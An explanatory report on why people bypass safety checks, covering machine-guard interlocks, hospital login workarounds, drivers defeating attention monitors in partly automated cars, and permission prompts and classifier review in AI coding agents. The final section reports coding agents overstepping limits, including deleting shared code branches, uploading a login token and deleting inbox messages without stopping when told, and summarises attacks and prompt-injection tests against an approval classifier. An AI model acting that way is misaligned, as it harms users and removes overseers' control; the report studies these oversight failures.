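| Result | The machine is not safe | There is an incentive to reduce |

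The two cases need different fixes. For polishing, the manufacturer has to provide a safe way to do the task, or the factory has to polish parts somewhere else. Warning the operator would not help, because the parts would still need polishing. For changing parts, a faster brake would shorten the wait. If it cut the wait from ten seconds to three, defeating the guard would save the operator at most ten minutes per shift.

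Under the method, a bad result still counts even if the task is rare. According to a DGUV guide, workers might not undo a bypass they made for a rare task, so the guard can stay bypassed permanently. The 69 percent figure from the older survey supports this.

The result can be wrong if the assessor is dishonest or doesn't know how the machine is used. A manufacturer that assesses its own machine has a reason to decide that every task is possible, and a designer may not know that operators polish parts on the lathe. Another DGUV guide recommends involving the machine's future operators, who are more likely to know.

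### How ISO 14119 uses the method

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, includes the insurers' method. *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from Fortress Safety, which sells safety equipment, explains that the standard requires designers to minimize the motivation for defeating an interlock. Designers start with basic measures for choosing and installing the device, then deal with any motivation that remains.

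This goes further than telling manufacturers to make interlocks harder to defeat. If the lathe's interlock were harder to defeat and nothing else changed, the operator could not polish the part. The nearly hard stop for warfarin similarly kept some patients from getting drugs they needed.

The standard is still current. ISO published the third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), in September 2024, and the British version, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2025), incorporated a European amendment in June 2026.

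Nobody appears to have shown that the scoring method reduces bypassing. The survey from 2020 to 2022 had no question about whether anyone had assessed the machines with the method, and its results can't be compared directly with those of the older survey. Even a clear decline in bypassing could have come from newer machines or stricter inspections. The method is a reasonable way to find tasks that a guard makes impossible, but a manufacturer may find one and leave the machine unchanged.

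The insurers could test the method on one model of machine. Inspectors would count defeated guards in a group of factories, and the manufacturer would then remove the incentives that the assessment had identified from the machines in half of those factories. The inspectors would count again a year later.

### The compliance budget

The insurers' method scores each guard separately, but a worker has to put up with all the rules at once. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) considered this combined burden in *The Compliance Budget*, a paper on computer security. They interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply only up to a threshold. The "budget" is the total effort an employee will accept, and an organization should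 use it on the rules that matter most.

Suppose an employee will tolerate 15 minutes of security tasks a day, and existing rules take 12. A new check that takes 5 minutes brings the total to 17. The employee may then skip the new check, or do it and skip an older, more important one. A manager who judged the new check by itself would see only 5 extra minutes of work.

The idea could help explain why the Dutch nurses with more patients used more workarounds, since a busy nurse has less effort to spare. But 17 interviews can't establish that people have a single budget of effort for all rules. People might instead judge each rule separately and skip the ones that seem pointless. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work, which fits both explanations.

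Hospital logins illustrate workarounds well because clinicians use computers many times per shift. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Ross Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed clinicians to find out how they got around access rules. Koppel had also led the 2008 study of barcode scanning. The Register (2016) quotes the paper's conclusion that such workarounds are "the norm, rather than the exception" and that staff often teach them as correct practice.

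Boing Boing's *Healthcare workers prioritize helping people over information security (disaster ensues)* (2016) reproduces one of their examples. Nurses in a preparation area had to record exactly when a patient entered the operating room, which was two minutes away. When they used paper, they added two minutes to the current time and wrote that down before leaving. The new software rejected future times, so they stayed logged in, switched off the monitor, took the patient to the operating room and came back to enter the time. Anyone who switched the monitor on while they were away could presumably have read or changed records under the nurse's name.

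The nurses could have followed the login rule by logging out and in again, but that would have added a little effort to a return trip they already had to make because of the time field. Someone who assessed only the login screen might have blamed impatient nurses or shortened the automatic logout, which would have used up more of the effort the nurses were willing to put into following rules. Letting nurses enter a time two minutes ahead would remove both the return trip and the reason to stay logged in.

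Such a change could also help test the idea of a compliance budget. If nurses then became more careful about unrelated rules, such as not sharing passwords, that would suggest the rules draw on a shared budget. If they only stopped leaving that one computer logged in, it would be enough to use the simpler explanation that people judge each rule separately.

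## Drivers who defeat attention monitoring in partly automated cars

A partly automated car has to detect whether the driver is paying attention. This is harder than detecting whether the door on a machine guard is closed, because no sensor can measure attention directly. Carmakers measure something related, such as force on the steering wheel, and some drivers learn to produce that signal while doing something else.

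### How the car checks attention

Partial automation keeps a car in the center of its lane, holds a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation, for example if it doesn't detect a stopped truck. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise are examples.

Some cars check attention with a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. The driver has to move the wheel slightly, because the sensor may not register a hand that only rests on it. Other cars use a camera facing the driver and software to estimate where the driver is looking. The camera gives better evidence of attention, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

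When the driver fails the check, the car shows a reminder, then usually gives louder and more urgent warnings. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation for a while.

### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how drivers adapt to attention warnings. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that studies and rates cars. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

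Autopilot relied only on the wheel sensor at the time. The first reminder was silent, with a message on the central screen and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added tones, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers ended 98 percent of the warnings at the silent stage, usually by nudging the wheel.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
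| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended. Around silent reminders, they also spent more of their time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds."

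If the hand-position percentages apply to silent reminders, those that began with both hands off the wheel rose far more than the 26 percent overall increase, from about 52 per 1,000 miles in the first week to about 189 in the fourth. Reminders to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142, probably because drivers learned to move the wheel enough for the sensor. These figures are rough, partly because the video didn't show the driver's hands in nearly a fifth of cases.

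Reminding drivers who are already holding the wheel could cause alert fatigue, as irrelevant drug alerts may in doctors. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a silent reminder and 56 percent during it.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the rest. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts won't affect people who use the technology appropriately. That may be too confident, because in eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the warnings began. Still, a driver who ignores the tones until the car slows down is probably not paying much attention.

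The researchers examined only the periods around warnings, so we can't tell how attentive the drivers were during the rest of each trip. They also didn't compare driving with and without Autopilot.

### A month with Pilot Assist

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, made that comparison with 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They analyzed about 8,620 miles of highway driving and counted drivers as distracted when they were, for example, holding a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo changed the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

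| Share of time distracted | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2, unassisted | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Weeks 3–4, unassisted | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, presumably because they didn't yet trust it. IIHS's summary of the study nevertheless describes all three groups as more distracted with it.

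Their later increase is based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7 percent is about nine minutes of distraction across ten drivers. Group C provides much more data, with nearly 26 hours of Pilot Assist over the month. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used it, although in the last two weeks the difference from their unassisted driving could be due to chance.

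Group C also drove after Volvo had made the hands-off warnings more urgent, yet it was the most distracted group. This doesn't show that stronger warnings backfire, because the researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who drove more on highways, and the group's training emphasized the benefits of the automation.

### Satisfying the monitor and fooling it

The drivers in the Tesla study satisfied the monitor with real input, though a few used a knee. Other drivers buy a device to fool it. In June 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, sent a cease and desist letter to the seller of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the seller marketed it as a "nag reduction device," and its main function was to disable the check for hands on the wheel.

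A driver who nudges the wheel to stop each warning still has to respond regularly, so if that driver falls asleep, the warnings should escalate and the car should slow down. If the driver has defeated the sensor instead, there may be no warning at all, and the car's records may show that the driver was complying. Similarly, when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband barcode, the hospital's log shows a check that didn't take place.

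The two practices also need different remedies. A regulator can stop a company from selling a device, but that won't affect drivers who have learned the minimum that the monitor accepts. The IIHS studies can't show how common such devices are, because participants drove borrowed cars fitted with cameras.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, excludes 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In another 145, the Tesla lost grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident.

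The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people, and many of the crashes were avoidable. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. In 59, it was visible for at least five seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 480 feet. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

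NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria. This is the clearest evidence that the steering-wheel check was inadequate, because a driver could pass it and still fail to react to a visible hazard.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with automation that did so much of the driving. In the other cars it tested, automatic steering resumed after the driver steered briefly. In a Tesla, steering by hand switched the automatic steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

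This design was confusing because drivers had to apply some force to the steering wheel to pass the attention check, but too much force turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. This seems to have happened in the 111 crashes, although it's unclear how many of those drivers were responding to a reminder.

NHTSA's investigation can't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The automatic reports Tesla receives are mostly of crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The agency therefore based its finding of a defect largely on how the crashes happened.

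### The 2023 recall and its effect

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse." Tesla responded with a software update that added warnings and checks. Drivers who repeatedly failed to take responsibility for the car would face "eventual suspension" from the automatic steering, according to Tesla's recall report as quoted by Teslarati.

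NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the software remedy by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and Tesla had said that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera obscured and couldn't identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. When the camera had a clear view, updated cars may still have warned drivers sooner than they did before the update.

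The 20 crashes show that the update didn't solve the problem completely, but it may still have had some effect. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes happened in the four and a half months after the update began, a rate of between four and five a month.

This apparent fall is only weak evidence that the update worked. Cars didn't all receive it at once, some reports may have arrived late, and the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a conclusion to the inquiry.

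### Cameras, texting and sleeping drivers

The cars in the Tesla study had cabin cameras, but Autopilot didn't use them to monitor drivers. Electrek reports that Tesla now uses the camera to track drivers' eyes, which should make it harder to get past the monitoring without looking at the road.

However, Tesla has also moved to relax its demands on drivers. In December 2025, someone asked Elon Musk, its chief executive, whether drivers could text while using the latest version of Full Self-Driving. The system can obey traffic signals and change lanes, but the driver must still supervise it. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts said this was illegal.

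Relaxing attention monitoring in light traffic is risky even if the software usually assesses traffic correctly, because the driver is there to catch its mistakes. If the same software also controls when the driver must pay attention, a single failure to detect something on the road could cause the car to miss the hazard and let the driver look away.

Cameras have weaknesses too. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, reported on two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Three people died, and neither Ford driver braked. The monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). One of the drivers was drunk and using a phone.

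The NTSB called for federal performance standards for partial automation and for monitors that detect distraction better. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and NHTSA already had three BlueCruise investigations under way, Shepardson reported for Reuters. IIHS had begun rating the safeguards in 2024 to encourage improvements. Nearly all of the 14 systems it assessed did poorly, according to the car news site Motor1.

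In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi added to public pressure on NHTSA with a letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how the safeguards work when the camera can't see the driver properly.

The videos can't show how often drivers sleep, since people film and post only what catches their attention. They also don't show whether a monitor failed, a driver had defeated it, or the warnings were about to start. NHTSA also had two open investigations of Full Self-Driving, but these mainly concerned how the software drives, including traffic violations and its performance in poor visibility.

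### Careless drivers or a system that invites inattention?

One explanation is that the system is sound but some drivers misuse it. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention, and 10 of the 14 drivers Mueller and colleagues studied never caused a lockout. Even without any assistance, the Volvo drivers were distracted 10 to 19 percent of the time, so automation is not the only reason people pick up their phones.

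The other explanation is that the system makes drivers less attentive because it usually works well. A driver who has supervised it for hundreds of uneventful miles has little reason to expect the next mile to be different. NHTSA largely accepted this view when it described the misuse of Autopilot as "foreseeable" and blamed a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

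The changes over time favor the second explanation. Drivers in Volvo groups A and B were more distracted with Pilot Assist at the end of the month than at the start, whereas carelessness alone should have left them about equally distracted throughout. Growing comfort with an unfamiliar car might explain some of the increase, but their distraction in unassisted driving changed much less.

However, the drivers chose when to turn on the automation, and some may have done so because they already wanted to answer a message or eat lunch. To test whether automation itself leads drivers to do other things, researchers could randomly choose the trips on which it is available and film the driver throughout. They could test monitors in a similar way, by giving drivers of the same car model different warning schedules.

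Crash records can't settle whether inattentive drivers are careless or have been lulled by a reliable system, because they leave out the trips on which an inattentive driver arrived safely. The distinction matters a great deal to a court deciding whether to blame the driver or the carmaker, but less to a regulator deciding whether to require better monitoring, since both kinds of driver need a warning when they stop watching the road.

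## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Carmakers use cameras and sensors to try to detect whether a driver is paying attention. The companies that make AI coding agents have mostly relied on a simpler check, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. But a user can approve a request without reading it, and the record of the approval looks the same either way.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks. The user describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

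A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop an AI coding agent's command before it runs. Reviewing the finished code isn't enough, because by then the agent may have deleted a database or sent a password to another computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects may leave no trace in the code.

The prompts also interrupt work that the user wanted to hand over. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, so a user couldn't start a long task and walk away, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that the prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

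### Ways to avoid the prompts

One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage stays inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious because users have to configure each new capability. It also says that tasks that need the internet or the user's own machine break the isolation.

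Another way to bypass permission prompts is Claude Code's "dangerously skip permissions" setting, which lets nearly every command run immediately without any check. Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments. The setting is an override because Claude Code itself offers it.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, reviews commands in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review. The classifier compares most other actions with the user's messages and a list of rules, such as a rule against sending secrets outside the organization. A quick first pass clears most actions, and the classifier then reasons at more length about the rest. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier to prevent the agent from talking it into approving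 an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Many users had already found ways to see fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent had skipped all prompts at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Almost half of those using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less risky, but the figures don't separate them out.

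### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Other users kept the prompts and approved nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. It takes the later figure as a sign that many people approve commands without reviewing them. It notes that users, by contrast, reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task.

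Neither figure measures how carefully users read the requests. Most commands are routine, so the base-rate problem with drug alerts applies here too. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99 percent of them, a higher rate than that of Anthropic's users.

Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the option in Claude Code as "No, keep planning." A user may choose it because they want a different design, without seeing danger in the first one.

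The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 percent of prompts means that rejections fell by more than half, from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which commands were dangerous, which is easiest if they plant a dangerous command themselves.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Each tester saw one such command, for a total of 1,053.

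Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. The table shows the full breakdown, calculated from the counts Anthropic published.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | **937 (89.0%)** | **116 (11.0%)** | **1,053** |

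If the tester and the classifier had each been able to stop commands, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have made almost no difference.

Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83 percent of them even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or not understood the commands. The decline could also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had been clicking fastest all along.

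A more serious weakness is that the testers had little at stake, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. A developer who might lose a year's work would probably read more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. A better test would plant harmless decoys in the real projects of developers who had agreed to it, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

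The classifier's 89 percent is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent. In Anthropic's March results, though, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the high score.

The March results also include a harder test, using 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

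Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to want longer unattended sessions. It reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 percent more code changes. This commercial interest is a good reason to look at other researchers' findings, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

### People do better with fewer, plainer requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped.

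The requests in Yan's experiment were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Any of these differences might explain the better result. The unwanted actions were also milder and more debatable. For example, most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9 percent of those seven, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful, although some studies of drug alerts suggest that fewer alerts can. The result also shows that when a reviewer flags a problem but leaves the decision to the user, the user may still approve the action. Claude Code's classifier initially avoids this by blocking the action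 itself, but the problem could return if repeated blocks cause Claude Code to start prompting the user again.

A third group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow each kind of action, forbid it or be asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group when asked about them. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized.

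### Classifiers do worse when the request is vague

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifiers that automatically review actions in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs or deleting old files, and deliberately left some limits unstated in each request. One user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the classifier approved.

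| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Permitted actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |

These results are compatible with the 89 percent in Anthropic's test, because the commands planted there were clearly dangerous, while those in this test could be recognized as wrong only by someone who knew what the user had meant. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A classifier can't enforce a limit that nobody has written down, but the user can, though only by reading the permission prompt.

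Replacing the classifier with a stronger model did not reliably help, but stating the limits in the request from the start did. When Yang and colleagues did this, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the classifiers had nothing to block. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and an ordinary user would probably leave some out. The small samples and deliberately vague requests also mean these percentages don't estimate how often the classifiers fail in everyday work.

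In its own tests, Anthropic had found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, built synthetic attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

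That perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time when the same models ran with no permission prompts and no classifier. Automatic review seems to have made more difference in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with review.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

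In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 65 of 97 (67 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of whether a developer closely reviews the actions they approve.

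The 61 percent figure may overstate the problem, because it includes any developer who was lax about at least one of the survey's seven types of action. Across all respondents, 36 percent often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, which could be reasonable in a sandbox. Another result is harder to defend: 21 percent often approved an agent's requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

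Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less casual about approving several risky types of action, perhaps because they were used to checking something specific.

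All of these findings are self-reported. Respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were duplicates or were completed too quickly.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people how they handled the prompts. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would be a sensible use of a limited compliance budget. If users do this, the high approval rate is less worrying. The planted commands suggest that many don't, although the testers had less at stake.

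Anthropic's February 2026 study of its usage records found that people supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

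The Decoder is more skeptical and points out that the increase in interruptions is modest. Experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns finish uninterrupted. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Watching an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions when a single command can do the damage, because a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

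### What damage shows about skipped prompts

Coding agents have caused damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions, cites irreversible actions on working systems by products including Replit, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Anthropic's internal log records one agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

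It's harder to show that skipped prompts were to blame, because that requires knowing whether the prompts were off and whether the user would have rejected the command if they had been on. Anthropic doesn't say which setting its engineers were using. In one case that Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting," but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had relied on a written instruction that the software did not enforce, rather than skipping a prompt.

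Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closest to measuring the harm. A model graded the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent of sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode.

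These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can be misleading. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be harmful, so auto mode would look safer despite having slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the numbers needed to rule this out. People may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. And the comparison leaves out sessions with all prompts off, so we can't use it to tell how much harm skipping them causes.

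### What administrators can lock

Anthropic lets administrators disable the setting that allows staff to skip all permission prompts, turn off auto mode, and choose the mode in which sessions start. They can ban particular commands in every mode, or require a person to approve certain commands while the classifier reviews the rest. According to Anthropic, a separate setting lists the code repositories, storage and internet domains the organization trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work.

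Enforced rules are more reliable than instructions typed into the conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying," the classifier will block a deployment, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends an enforced rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

If an organization disabled both the skip setting and auto mode, the prompts would return, but developers could still approve them without reading them. Limiting what an agent can reach works even when nobody is paying attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53 percent of developers restricted their agents' access, and only 20 percent logged or audited what the agents did.

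### How other agents compare

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that gave them little information or control. Claude and Codex both prompted the user for approval by default. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, with no way to grant it in advance. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

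Anthropic has since moved further toward automatic review. On August 14, 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated scripts still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organizations with a special setup for US health privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

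### Did the new default remove the cause?

People bypassed the prompts mainly because there were too many of them, and auto mode removes most of them. This resembles the remedy for bypassed machine guards, in which the manufacturer provides a safe way to do the job. A second model still checks the risky commands, so auto mode does more than officially permit people to stop reading. It is very likely an improvement for someone who approved everything unread.

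The benefit should be largest for people who had turned off every check, but a new default affects them least. Anthropic left existing settings in place and, at most, asked those users once whether they wanted to switch. Comparing the number of sessions that started with all prompts off before and after August 14 would show how many switched.

For people who read the prompts carefully, the new default makes the workaround official, since commands now run without anyone reading them. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for these users. In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can switch back to manual mode for such work, but a default most affects people who never change it, and some of them may not realize that a task is high-stakes.

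Users don't state all the limits they have in mind, and auto mode also leaves this problem largely unsolved. An agent could ask when a request is unclear, and 57 percent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous. But according to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This is understandable because the mode is meant to reduce interruptions, but one question about whose files to delete would be more useful than dozens of requests to approve routine commands.

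Developers may also turn off the classifier and skip every check if it keeps blocking permitted commands, just as others turned off the prompts. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

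Making actions reversible would reduce the damage when a person or a classifier makes a mistake. In experiments for *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the software rolled back any command that the reviewer blocked. A rollback could restore a deleted file, but it couldn't recall a password that the agent had already sent to someone else.
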